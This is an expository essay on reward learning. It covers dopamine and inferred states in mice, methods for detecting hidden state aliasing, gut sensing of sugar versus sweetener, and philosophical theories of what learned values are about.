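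In all sessions, models that inferred the situation best fit the animals' choices. In five mice, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related area that receives much of its dopamine from the midbrain, also matched the inferring model's errors better. As in the port task, a reward on one lever affected the dopamine response to a later reward on the other.

The researchers then destroyed neurons on both sides of the brain in the ventral hippocampus, part of a structure better known for memory and navigation. The five mice with this damage chose the better lever less often than three control mice did, and their choices looked less like inference and more like those of the simple value learner. Damage to just one side left behavior intact but removed most traces of inference from the dopamine signal on that side. Mice with damage on both sides could still learn from reward, but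 more crudely, tying value to levers and recent outcomes.

Recordings from 592 hippocampal neurons in three other mice showed activity that might support this inference. About 40% of the neurons responded differently depending on which lever the mouse chose, and about 20% depending on whether that lever was currently the good one. About 30% responded according to which of the two overall arrangements was in force, whichever lever the mouse chose. The researchers trained a program to recognize the arrangement from neural activity on one choice in each arrangement, and it could then recognize the arrangement on the other choice too, so the activity did not just represent one particular combination of lever and payout.

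It is harder to settle whether mice compute probabilities, because a learner could raise the value of the lever it chose and lower the value of the other by a fixed rule, with no belief about any hidden arrangement. Mishchanchuk and colleagues included such rules among their models and found that inference fit better. Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) got a less clear result from the animals' behavior in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*. They gave five mice a faster task with two ports, one rewarded 75% of the time and the other never, and fitted eight models.

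The two models that used Bayes' rule scored about 530 points better than a standard value learner on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. Four more elaborate value learners, which had no beliefs but could forget unchosen options or change how fast they learned, scored about 650 to 680 points better than the standard one. These four fit the behavior at least as well as the Bayesian models, but with only five mice, the researchers couldn't tell whether they were really better.

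The Bayesian models best explained the dopamine measurements. Qü and colleagues tested how well each model's prediction errors explained dopamine release on trials they had not used for fitting. The Bayesian models improved on the standard learner by 81 and 119 units of log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under a model. No other model improved on it by more than 23. One reason was that the dopamine response to a reward never disappeared, even after several rewards in a row. An animal that allows for an unannounced switch should always be slightly surprised by a reward, whereas the value learners' prediction errors kept shrinking toward zero.

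The same study has little data on the clearest test, in which a mouse gets a reward at one port, switches, and immediately gets a reward at the other. This sequence occurred only 94 times in 30,707 trials, because the bad port never gave rewards. Qü and colleagues also found that adding reward-driven learning to their Bayesian model didn't improve its account of the animals' choices. So the prediction errors that matched dopamine so well explained little of the mice's behavior.

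Some researchers dispute that dopamine carries a prediction error. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* builds on a proposal that dopamine is a teaching signal for learning which events cause which. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested how responses to a cue weaken when rewards also arrive without it. When extra rewards came unannounced, mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. The number of extra rewards therefore can't explain the effect by itself. A commentary on the study, *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), presents the result as support for prediction errors computed on belief states.

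Even researchers who accept prediction errors disagree about the states on which those errors are based. *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model* (Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the usual assumption that the predictions come from a single chain of moments in time. If the criticism is right, it is another reason to doubt that a simple list of sensations, each with its own value, can explain the predictions.

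### How value spreads to things that look alike

Appearance may still strongly influence learned value. Schultz and colleagues noted in the 1990s that dopamine neurons respond to unrewarding things that resemble rewarding ones, and a simple value learner would do the same. Suppose a learner describes a juice pouch by two features, foil and a printed apple, and computes value by adding one weight for each feature it sees. After many full pouches, each weight is 0.5, so it values the pouch at 1. If it then sees a paper carton with the same apple, it values the carton at 0.5 because of the apple, even though it has never tasted anything from a carton.

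Decreases in value also spread. If the carton holds nothing the learner wants, the error is −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for the apple falls to 0.45. This lowers the pouch's value to 0.95, because the pouch looks a bit like the carton.

A learner with belief states also values the carton, but because an apple on the package makes juice more likely. After one disappointing carton, it can infer that cartons are a different kind of thing and leave its value for pouches unchanged. But if the carton suggests that the manufacturer has started cheating, the value of pouches should fall too. How far value spreads in this learner depends on what the similarity between packages is evidence of, whereas in the simple learner it depends on how similar they look.

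Babayan's mice fit somewhere between these descriptions. They learned their hidden states from two reward sizes, and a new size took its value from whichever familiar size it resembled. In the table, a block of 8 microliters has an expected reward of 0.94, though the true amount is 0.78. The odor was the same throughout, so it can't account for this spread of value by similarity, which runs through an inferred state.

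A dopamine response to a lookalike could reflect a value attached to its appearance or to the state the animal infers from that appearance. Telling these apart would require changing what the appearance indicates without changing the appearance itself. For example, an animal could learn that the lookalike is empty in one room and full in another. A value based on appearance alone would be the same in both rooms.

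### How much inference the mice needed

These experiments are strong evidence that dopamine signals in trained mice depend on more than the current sensation. The same odor or port produced different responses depending on what the animal could infer from earlier events, and damage to particular brain regions removed the difference. The experiments are weaker evidence that the animals make these inferences according to the formulas. Blanco-Pozo's and Mishchanchuk's mice learned much less from a missing reward than from a reward, and the models that best fit their behavior treated a missing reward as nearly uninformative about which side was good. In Blanco-Pozo's task, a missing reward was just as informative as a reward, so an ideal reasoner would have used it.

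The hidden states were also few and simple: two reward sizes, two lever arrangements, or a trial that was still running and one that was over. The mice had practiced extensively. Blanco-Pozo's 18 animals completed 181,323 trials, about 10,000 each. Qü's mice trained for about ten days before the researchers began measuring dopamine, and Qü and colleagues note that they can't say whether the animals started out as simple value learners and switched to inference later. A child who meets one odd pouch among many ordinary ones has had no such practice and must first work out that a second kind of pouch exists.

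In Babayan's model, the researchers specified the hidden states, assuming one for small rewards and another for big ones. Blanco-Pozo's network learned them by learning to predict what it would observe next. It could learn to distinguish a good port from a bad one because the difference eventually affected which outcomes it observed. If a dummy never led to different observations from the real thing, this kind of training would not push a network to represent dummies separately.

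An inferred state is therefore still an internal state, built from past observations and whatever the brain started with. If two children start with the same expectations, shake their pouches and hear the same slosh, both value their pouches at 0.97, even if one pouch is a dummy.

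## How can a learner find out that something is a fake, and what happens to its value then?

A child can learn to treat a dummy pouch differently from a full one only if the difference between them affects the child somehow. Suppose the dummies have a visible seam down the back that real pouches lack. A child who has only ever attended to the foil and the printed apple has no internal state that records the seam. Other dummies might look right from every side, so that only a test or a later consequence reveals them, such as silence when the child shakes them or a mouthful of water. Both kinds are detectable fakes, and a learner can split the internal state it uses for all pouches and store a separate value for them. A dummy would be undetectable if it sloshed, tasted and nourished like the real thing whatever the child did with it, and differed only in some fact that no test reveals. No amount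 of experience could give such a dummy a value of its own.

### Errors that never settle

A learner that uses one internal state for two different things gets no direct signal that they differ, but its prediction errors can provide a clue. If a fifth of the pouches are dummies and the stored value has settled at 0.8, each full pouch produces an error of +0.2 and each dummy an error of −0.8. These errors average to zero, but their variance, here the average of their squares, stays at 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 however long the child practices.

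Jodogne and Piater (2007), in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, built a learning program around this clue. The program learns to act from camera images, and it begins by treating every image as the same internal state. Once it has learned values, it goes back through its stored experience and collects the prediction errors for each internal state and action. If their variance exceeds a threshold, the program suspects aliasing. It then looks for a visual feature, a small patch such as a corner or a bit of texture, that best sorts the errors into two consistent groups. For each candidate it computes

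$$p_{+}\,\sigma^2_{+} + p_{-}\,\sigma^2_{-}$$

where $p_+$ is the share of images that contain the feature, $\sigma^2_+$ is the variance of the errors in those images, and $p_-$ and $\sigma^2_-$ are the same quantities for the images without it. The program picks the feature with the lowest result and divides the internal state in two. For the pouches, sorting by the seam gives one group in which every error is −0.8 and another in which every error is +0.2, so the result is 0. Sorting by a crease that turns up equally often on both kinds of pouch leaves it at about 0.16.

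Jodogne and Piater tested the program in a simulated maze with transparent walls and a floor covered in pictures. The program saw only the patch of floor around it. That patch always contained enough detail to identify the place, so the program confused places only when it had not yet learned to use the features that distinguished them. After 84 rounds of refinement it had selected 200 of the 2,298 available features and divided its images into 205 internal states. It chose the correct action everywhere the researchers checked, and its values closely resembled those of a learner that knew its exact coordinates.

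This test can mislead when rewards are random. A vending machine that delivers juice 80% of the time at random produces the same errors as the mixed pouches, with the same variance, although there is only one kind of machine. A large variance is therefore a reason to look for a hidden difference, but it doesn't prove there is one. For this reason, Jodogne and Piater split a state only if a statistical test finds that the errors with and without the feature differ significantly. This isn't a complete safeguard when a learner has thousands of features to try, because a test that wrongly passes one useless feature in twenty will pass about fifty in every thousand. The original program also couldn't undo a useless split, so the researchers added a step that merges internal states with similar properties.

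### Two ways of estimating the same value

Sorting by features works only if the learner can perceive the difference when the error occurs. The child whose kitchen cupboard holds only full pouches and whose garage cupboard holds only dummies can't tell them apart once they are out. If the child visits both cupboards equally often and doesn't remember which one a pouch came from, the pouch in hand is worth 0.5, and its errors are +0.5 or −0.5. The variance test flags these errors, but the pouch has no feature to split on. The cupboards can be told apart, but the test detects nothing there. With a discount of 0.9, one-step TD gives each cupboard a value of 0.45, so opening either one always produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.

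Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, find such places by estimating each value in two ways. A setting called λ determines how far a TD learner relies on stored values. At λ = 0 it learns from the next state's stored value, and at λ = 1 it waits for all the reward to come in. If every observation identifies a single world state, the two methods end up with the same values. If not, they can disagree:

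| Observation | One-step TD (λ = 0) | Waiting for all reward (λ = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen cupboard | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Garage cupboard | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Pouch in hand | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gap is large at the cupboards for the same reason as at the doors in the Tiger problem. Allen and colleagues combine such gaps into a single number, the lambda discrepancy. In their notation $Q^{\lambda}_{\pi}$ is the table of learned values for each observation and action under a way of acting $\pi$, and the discrepancy is the size of the difference between two such tables:

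$$\Lambda_{\pi}^{\lambda_1,\lambda_2} = \left\lVert Q_{\pi}^{\lambda_1} - Q_{\pi}^{\lambda_2} \right\rVert$$

They prove that if even one way of acting produces a discrepancy, almost every way of acting does, so the learner doesn't need to happen on the right behavior to discover that it is missing something.

Pure chance does not produce a discrepancy, because both methods value the random vending machine at 0.8. In this respect the comparison is more reliable than a variance test, but it misses some fakes that a variance test can detect. If seamed dummies turn up at random in a single box and the child ignores seams, both methods again give 0.8. Allen and colleagues show that when the merged situations always occur in the same proportions, whatever came before, the learner's problem is equivalent to one with no hidden states and some randomness in the outcomes. The lambda discrepancy can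 therefore reveal a fake that earlier events predict, but the variance test and a search through features are better suited to finding an overlooked seam.

The discrepancy can also miss clues that matter only in combination. Allen and colleagues built a task in which a learner sees two colors in sequence, then chooses up or down. Up is correct if the colors belong to the same family, such as red and then pink, and down is correct otherwise. Neither color predicts anything alone, so every observation has an expected reward of zero and the two methods give the same values. The researchers found that adding almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory made the values differ.

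Allen and colleagues also use memory to reduce the discrepancy. The learner updates its memory after each observation and action, and they adjust the update rule to make the discrepancy smaller. One bit is enough for the child to remember which cupboard the pouch came from. "Pouch from the kitchen" then has a value of 1 and "pouch from the garage" a value of 0, and both methods give the cupboards values of 0.9 and 0. A child who shakes pouches also needs memory, because a pouch that stayed silent looks no different a minute later.

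On larger tasks, the researchers gave a neural network with memory two value estimates with different λ and trained it to reduce the difference between them, alongside its normal training. The tasks were Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of a task in which a robot must remember which rocks it has sampled. Over 30 runs on each, this network did better than the same kind of network without the extra objective. In the larger rock task, the ordinary network quickly learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. The proofs apply only to fully learned values, so these results are the main evidence that the comparison also helps while the estimates are still rough.

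An older remedy, Whitehead and Ballard's program, identified ambiguous internal states and learned to avoid them. A child might likewise give up on a box after finding too many dummies in it. The child would avoid the dummies but also miss the full pouches in the box, and would still have only one value for both.

### What the fake is worth after the split

Splitting an internal state doesn't itself change any value. Suppose the child now records whether a pouch has a seam, and both new internal states inherit the old value of 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first watery seamed pouch lowers the seamed value to 0.72. The value falls below 0.4 after seven such pouches and below 0.1 after twenty. At first, then, the child can tell a dummy from a full pouch but still reaches for it almost as eagerly as before. Meanwhile the value of smooth pouches climbs toward 1, since dummies no longer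 pull it down.

A learner can shorten this lag if it has kept its past experiences as well as the values it learned from them. After each split, Jodogne and Piater's program sorts its stored experiences again by the new feature and recomputes all the values. A child who remembered which of the earlier pouches had seams could likewise work out that the seamed ones had always been watery, and lower their value without drinking another.

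The learner may add a weight for the seam to the weight for foil instead of creating a new state. The first watery pouches then also lower the value of full ones, as the disappointing carton did. With more experience of both kinds, the foil weight approaches 1 and the seam weight approaches −1. The seam then has a negative value that cancels the foil's positive value, whereas a learner with a separate state for each kind of pouch learns only that the watery kind is worth nothing.

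A learner that infers what the thing is can be much faster. Suppose the child gives a 10% probability to the idea that every seamed pouch is a dummy, and otherwise assumes that seams mean nothing and a fifth of all pouches are dummies. Each watery seamed pouch is five times as likely if seams mark dummies. The value of the next seamed pouch then changes as follows:

| Watery seamed pouches so far | Value after the split under TD | Value for the inferring child |
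|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

A single full pouch with a seam would refute the idea and immediately return the value to 0.8. A TD learner with a high learning rate could also lower its value quickly, though it would overreact to bad luck, so a fast drop alone doesn't show that the learner is inferring anything. A drop without any tasting would be better evidence, for example after the child watches someone fill the pouches with water, or after a person learns from a label that something is a copy. Even the inferring child depends on earlier learning, because it must already know from experience that juice is good and water is not especially good.

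### Sugar and sweetener

Mice can learn to tell artificial sweetener from real sugar. Sweeteners such as acesulfame K act on the same taste receptor as sugar but supply the body with no sugar. In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) offered mice a choice between glucose and acesulfame K solutions that were about equally attractive. Naive mice at first drank both at similar rates. Within 24 hours their preference had shifted sharply toward glucose, and by 48 hours they drank almost nothing else. Mice bred without a working sense of sweet taste also switched to glucose, so mice can learn the difference without the tongue's sweet receptors.

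The intestine appears to detect the difference between sugar and sweetener. Tan and colleagues found that glucose activated a region of the brainstem, the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract, even when they delivered it straight to the gut, but sweetener did not. Cutting the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, on both sides eliminated the response to glucose in the gut. They also identified the likely sensor, SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the cells lining the intestine. A drug that blocks SGLT1 greatly reduced the vagus nerve cells' response to glucose. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* later reported that mice without the SGLT1 gene had no vagal response to sugar in the gut, although they still responded to fat.

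Tan and colleagues then used a toxin to stop the sugar-activated brainstem neurons from passing on signals. The six treated mice still preferred both sweetener and glucose to water. But when they had to choose between glucose and sweetener for two days, they drank equal amounts of both and never learned to prefer the glucose.

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, worked with mice that had already learned the difference between sugar and sweetener. They found that neuropod cells, which line the first part of the intestine and connect directly with the vagus nerve, signal sugar with one chemical messenger, glutamate, and sweetener with another. In eight mice whose neuropod cells carried a light-sensitive protein, they silenced the cells with light from a soft optical fiber in the gut while the mice chose between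 sucrose and the sweetener sucralose for an hour. These mice took 58.9% of their drink from the sucrose, compared with 90.8% in five littermates without the protein. Blocking glutamate receptors in the gut of four other mice cut their preference for sucrose from 82.4% to 44.0%.

When the light was off again, the preference came back. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that the mice still preferred sugar while the light was on but could not tell which drink was sugar. This fits their procedure, because they swapped the sides of the bottles each time, so a mouse could not rely on where the sugar had been before. But if the signal from the gut is part of what makes sucrose rewarding, silencing it would make sucrose less worth drinking during that hour, even for a mouse that knew which bottle was which. A one-hour test of intake cannot distinguish between these explanations.

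The gut signal alone can't guide a mouse to the right spout before it drinks. For one bottle to gain value over the other, the mouse must be able to tell them apart beforehand, perhaps by position. In *Voluntary intake of non-caloric sweetener drives conditioned bottle-position preference in mice*, researchers replaced the water on one side of the cage with saccharin solution overnight and then put water back. The mice learned to prefer the position where the saccharin had been.

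That result also shows that a sweetener, unlike a dummy full of water, has some value of its own. Tan and colleagues measured which drink the mice chose, not how much they valued each one, so their data don't establish that the sweetener's value fell. Sugar's value may have risen more instead, because sugar delivered sweetness and then a signal from the gut.

The second check can also be fooled. Tan and colleagues gave mice a modified glucose molecule called MDG, which SGLT1 carries into cells but the body can't use for energy. The mice came to prefer it over sweetener, just as they did real glucose. Fructose, which does supply energy, did not activate the glucose-sensing vagal neurons and did not create a preference. The researchers also produced a preference without any sugar. They gave eight mice a designer receptor that let a drug switch on the relevant brainstem neurons, then added the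 drug to whichever of two artificially sweetened flavors the mice liked less. After two days, the mice's preference for that flavor had risen from 18% to 61%, while mice without the receptor hardly changed. So the mice that gave up acesulfame K had learned which drink activated a particular sensor, not which one would nourish them, though in a mouse's natural diet the foods that activate that sensor mostly are nourishing.

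Scientists still disagree about the route by which the gut signals glucose to the brain. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, notes several studies in which cutting the vagus nerve below the diaphragm did not stop animals from learning to prefer flavors paired with glucose. Newer work supports the vagal route. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) reports that glucose in the intestine activates the frontal cortex through SGLT1, the vagus nerve and dopamine. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* (Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues, 2026) ties the vagus to the dopamine pathway that runs from the midbrain to the brain's reward areas. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that findings in rodents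 do not show that the same mechanisms determine children's food choices.

### Fakes that nothing exposes

The mice could tell sugar from sweetener because the two eventually affected them differently. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* examines what happens when there is no such difference. It considers learners whose reward depends on the state of the world and does not arrive as a signal they can sense. In one example, two world states are worth 1 and 0 but look the same and have the same consequences for everything the learner will ever observe. The learner should always take one action under the first of two hypotheses about the world, and always take the other action under the second.

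A learner has a machine with two buttons. In one possible world, the left button delivers real pouches and the right button delivers perfect dummies. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. The learner can press either button as often as it likes and can recover from any mistake, but it can't learn which button to press. Before the first press, its history is the same in both worlds, so it chooses left with the same probability in both. Whichever button it presses, it observes the same thing in both worlds, so the same argument applies to every later press. If a real pouch is worth 1 and a dummy is worth 0, a learner that presses left on a share $p$ of its turns gets an average reward of $p$ in the first world and $1 - p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds it gets 0.5 or less per turn, however long it practices. A learner that knew which world it was in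 would get 1.

Probabilities don't help either, because Bayes' rule changes a belief only when the evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and here every observation is equally likely under both. A child who starts out 70% sure that the left button gives real pouches will still be 70% sure after a million presses. The child can value the left button at 0.7 and the right at 0.3, so a learner can give different values to a real thing and an undetectable fake, but it can't learn that difference from experience.

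This impossibility doesn't apply to rewards that are merely hard to check. The essay describes an agent that shapes scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. The agent can open a shutter to look, but this ruins the metal's shape. It must therefore leave most of its paperclips unseen, but it can open the shutter now and then to learn which lever movements work. Similarly, a child who opens a pouch to check for juice unseals it, but can still learn a lot about the other pouches in the box.

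Kosoy proposes to restore learning by defining rewards only over states that are distinguished by their observable consequences. Two world states count as one if they give the same probabilities of future observations under every course of action. Kosoy proves that for any reward of this kind, some experiment has a result that gives, on average, the correct reward for the state in which the experiment began. The perfect dummy is no longer a fake under this definition, because it and the real pouch are the same state. The problem becomes learnable because rewards can no longer depend on the difference between them. Kosoy also considers allowing rewards that do depend on such differences, and asking only that the learner do as well as it can by its own starting beliefs. A robot bodyguard could then care about what happens to its client after its own destruction, though nothing it observed could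 ever correct its beliefs about that.

The argument about the two buttons applies to any learner, including a person, whether it uses TD, computes belief states or plans ahead with a detailed model of the world. So if a TD learner gives a perfect dummy and a real pouch the same value, that isn't evidence either way about whether TD in particular leads learners to value appearances. A learner that wanted real juice more than anything would also give them the same value, because it couldn't tell them apart.

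TD has its own limitation when the learner remembers something that no future test could recover. Suppose a child has a watch that belonged to its grandfather, and the child watches somebody make an exact copy. The two watches look, sound and feel the same, but the child has kept track of which is which, so its internal state for each is different. A learner that scores the states it infers can go on valuing the original more. A plain TD learner moves the value of each watch toward the reward signals that follow, so if wearing either watch brings the same signals, the two values will converge, even though the child can tell the watches apart. The values would stay different only if the reward signal depended on what the child believed, so that wearing the watch it took to be its grandfather's felt better.

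## What makes a stored value about one thing and not another?

A learner can store values only under its own internal states, but those values can still be about things in the world. A child who knows which of two identical watches belonged to their grandfather has a separate internal state for each, and it is natural to say that one of those states is about the grandfather's watch. If values could only be about the internal states they are stored under, no child would ever value juice, and reaching for a dummy would never be a mistake.

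This reasoning confuses a representation's carrier with its content. The carrier is the physical or computational item that represents something, such as a word on paper, a pattern of firing neurons or an entry in a table. The content is what the item is about. The printed word "juice" is made of ink, but it is about a drink. Every thought is carried by a brain, so if carriers were always about themselves, people could think only about brains.

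Studying the carrier more closely doesn't tell us what a stored value is about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a column of mercury in a glass tube. Its height depends on both temperature and air pressure, so it could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and whether it measures temperature or pressure depends on its function. Similarly, a stored value could be about the child's own sensations, but we can't conclude that just from where the child stores it.

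A stored value has two parts that might be about something. These are an internal state, which identifies a situation such as "pouch in view", and a number, which is the worth assigned to that situation. The best-known philosophical theories of content mainly concern the state, while recent accounts of reward learning are more helpful for understanding the number.

### Why causes alone don't settle it

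A simple proposal is that an internal state is about whatever causes it. Let P be the state the child is in when it sees a foil pouch. Full pouches cause P, but so do dummies, so under this proposal P is about "full pouch or dummy", and a child who reaches for a dummy has made no mistake. Anything that triggers a state becomes part of its content, which makes error impossible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for an "or" statement. The problem is serious because philosophers often regard the capacity to be wrong as essential to representing anything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

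The distality problem arises because a perceptual state has a chain of causes. The pouch reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the retina sends signals that activate P. The pouch, the light and the retinal signal are all causes of P, so a theory has to explain why P is about the pouch and not the other two. People plainly do represent distant objects. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents the solid object itself, or they wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it.

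In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined whether probabilities could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. They considered eight rules that determine what a state is about using only the probabilities that connect it to its causes, along with 240 combinations of those rules. Some solved the first problem and some solved the second, but none solved both.

The pouch example shows why this is hard. Suppose full pouches activate P 95% of the time and dummies 85% of the time, and a fifth of all pouches are dummies. One of the rules is that P is about whichever cause makes P most probable. This rule favors "full pouch" over "full pouch or dummy", which activates P only 93% of the time, so P's activation by a dummy counts as a mistake. But the pouch affects P only through the retinal pattern, and if that pattern activates P 99% of the time, the rule makes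 P about the pattern. Another rule is that P is about whichever cause is most probable when P occurs. Under that rule, activation by a dummy can never be a mistake, because "full pouch or dummy" is always more probable than "full pouch".

### What the main theories imply about the dummy

Fodor's own solution is based on how the causes of P's activation depend on one another. Dummies activate P only because they look like full pouches, so if full pouches stopped activating P, dummies would stop too. But a child could learn to notice the seam on the dummies and stop responding to them, while full pouches went on activating P. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and on his account it makes P about full pouches, so reaching for a dummy is a mistake.

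Critics object that a drug or an electrode could activate P whether or not pouches did. They also raise the distality problem again. If pouches activate P through a single visual pattern, changing how pouches look would stop them from activating P, but the pattern would still activate it. The pouches' effect on P then depends on the pattern's effect, and not the other way around, so P would be about the pattern.

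For Fred Dretske, a state indicates something if, under suitable background conditions, that thing is certain to be present whenever the state occurs. To represent something, a state must also have the function of indicating it. This allows for error, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it. In his 1981 book, a state acquires this function through learning. If the child meets only full pouches while learning, P acquires the function of indicating juice, and P is false when a dummy later triggers it. But if a fifth of the pouches had been dummies all along, P would never have been a sure sign of juice, so it couldn't have acquired that function, and reaching for a dummy would not be a mistake.

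Fodor replied that learning has no clear end. A dummy shown just before the end of the learning period would also have activated P, so we could equally say that the child learned "juice or dummy". This objection is hard to answer for reward learners, because a temporal-difference (TD) learner keeps correcting its values with every sip.

Dretske later discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them down toward sediment with little oxygen. If somebody uses a bar magnet to draw them upward, they die. We can say that the bacteria misrepresented where the low-oxygen sediment was, or that they correctly followed the local magnetic field. Dretske thought the function of the magnets did not settle which description was right. He suggested that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. A child who recognizes juice by the pouch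 can learn to recognize it by a slosh, a smell or a word on a label. No fixed list of sensations covers all these ways, and the juice is what they have in common. Philosophers still disagree about whether this solves the distality problem.

Ruth Millikan focuses on the part of the system that uses the state. Vision produces P, and the system for reaching and drinking uses it. For her, P's content is the condition that had to hold for the using system to do its job on the occasions that explain why it persisted, through evolution or individual learning. Children keep reaching for pouches because pouches have had juice in them, so P is about juice, and it is false when the pouch is a dummy. Dretske's account requires dummies to be rare, but Millikan's requires only that juice was there often enough to make reaching worthwhile.

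Millikan's theory has consequences that many philosophers find strange. In a story by Paul Pietroski, color-blind animals called kimu acquire a mutation that puts them in a new brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, and every morning they climb a hill to see something red. This keeps them away from predators, the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection, so on Millikan's theory the brain state is about the absence of snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily run to a red flag planted among a group of them.

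Reward learning makes it hard to say which of a reward's effects a learned value is about. A drink from a full pouch puts juice in the child's mouth, delivers sugar to the gut and activates the brain's reward system, and all of these help to explain why the child keeps reaching. David Papineau's theory of desire faces the same difficulty. It holds that a desire is about the effect it has the purpose of producing, and that this purpose can come from evolution or from learning. But a desire for food leads to movement, eating, nutrition and better odds of survival. Papineau proposed counting only the most immediate effect at the level of analysis where the desire is a single working part, but it is controversial whether that is enough. The same question arises for the mice that came to prefer a form of glucose their bodies couldn't use. If their learned preference is about activating the gut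 sensor, the glucose satisfied it, but if it is about nourishment, the mice were mistaken.

In Karen Neander's theory, a sensory state is instead about whatever the system that produces it was selected to respond to, and a system can only be selected for responses it can make. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things. Millikan holds that the signal in the frog's brain means frog food, but Neander holds that it means something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes can't react to nutrition. She adds that the signal isn't about light, because the visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse.

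By the same reasoning, the child's vision can react to foil and a printed apple but not to the juice behind them, so P is about a foil pouch with an apple on it. A dummy is also such a pouch, so P is correct when the child sees one. P is still about an external object, not the child's sensations. Neander's theory covers only sensory and perceptual states, so the child could also have another state with the content "there is juice in there", which would be false of the dummy. On her theory, whether the child is mistaken to value the dummy depends on which of the two states the value belongs to.

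According to Shea (2018), a system that represents things must reliably produce some outcome from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to survival must have stabilized this outcome. The system must also produce it through internal parts that carry information about the world or correspond to its structure. A child gets juice from pouches at many angles and distances, and keeps reaching because it gets juice. P helps because it usually occurs when there is juice. P is therefore about juice, and responding to the dummy is a mistake.

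Shea argues that representation is useful in explanations because it can account for failure as well as success. The child crossed the kitchen and got nothing to drink because it mistook a dummy for a full pouch. If P were only about foil pouches, we could still explain why the child crossed the kitchen, but finding the foil dummy would count as a success. Critics question whether Shea's conditions are demanding enough, and his account may share some of the difficulties of Millikan's.

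According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has convincingly solved the frog problem, the question of what determines whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assesses the leading theories more optimistically. Others, including Daniel Dennett, think it does no harm if nothing settles which the signal means.

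### Twin Earth and the perfect fake

A dummy that nobody could ever detect raises the question that Hilary Putnam explored in 1975 with his Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks, tastes and quenches thirst just like water. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth know no chemistry, and everything seems the same to both when they say "water". Putnam argued that their words still refer to different liquids, because each person has dealt only with the liquid on their own planet.

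Suppose all the pouches in one town hold juice, and all the pouches in another hold a substitute that sloshes, tastes and nourishes just like juice. A child in each town has the same internal state on seeing a pouch and the same stored value of 1. By Putnam's reasoning, the first child's state is about juice and the second's is about the substitute, because what a state is about can depend on what the learner has dealt with as well as on what it can distinguish. If the first child is given the substitute and takes it for juice, the child is therefore wrong, even though nothing will ever reveal the error.

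Not every theory supports this conclusion. On Fodor's theory, P can't be about juice alone, because anything that stopped juice from activating P would also stop the substitute, and the reverse, so neither depends one-sidedly on the other. Critics make the same point with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called jade before chemists could tell them apart. On Neander's theory, P is about what the two drinks have in common, because no sense organ can respond to a difference that has no effects. It is less clear what Millikan's theory implies. Juice was present on the occasions that count, but it was worth reaching for because it tasted good and nourished the child, and the substitute would have done the same.

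Theories that rely on history face another problem. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that forms by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary past and has learned nothing, so on standard versions of these theories, its brain states aren't about anything. A chance copy of the child would have the same numbers stored under the same states and would reach for the same pouches, and many people find it hard to believe that those numbers wouldn't be about anything. Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is wrong, just as people in 1700 could have imagined water that wasn't H₂O. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by basing functions on what would help the organism, whatever its past.

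### What the number is about

Even if P is about juice, the value of 0.8 that the child stores under it may be about something else. Aronowitz (2024) points out in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that a reward in the standard theory is only a number that arrives at a particular time, and nothing in it identifies its source.

*Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) concludes that stored values represent expected reward, not things in the environment. It contrasts values with "fly detectors", cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving dots. Something outside the frog makes these cells fire, so it makes sense to ask whether they are about flies. Reward is different because a stimulus is rewarding only if it produces a reward signal in a particular animal, as sugar usually does in a capuchin monkey but doesn't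 in a cat.

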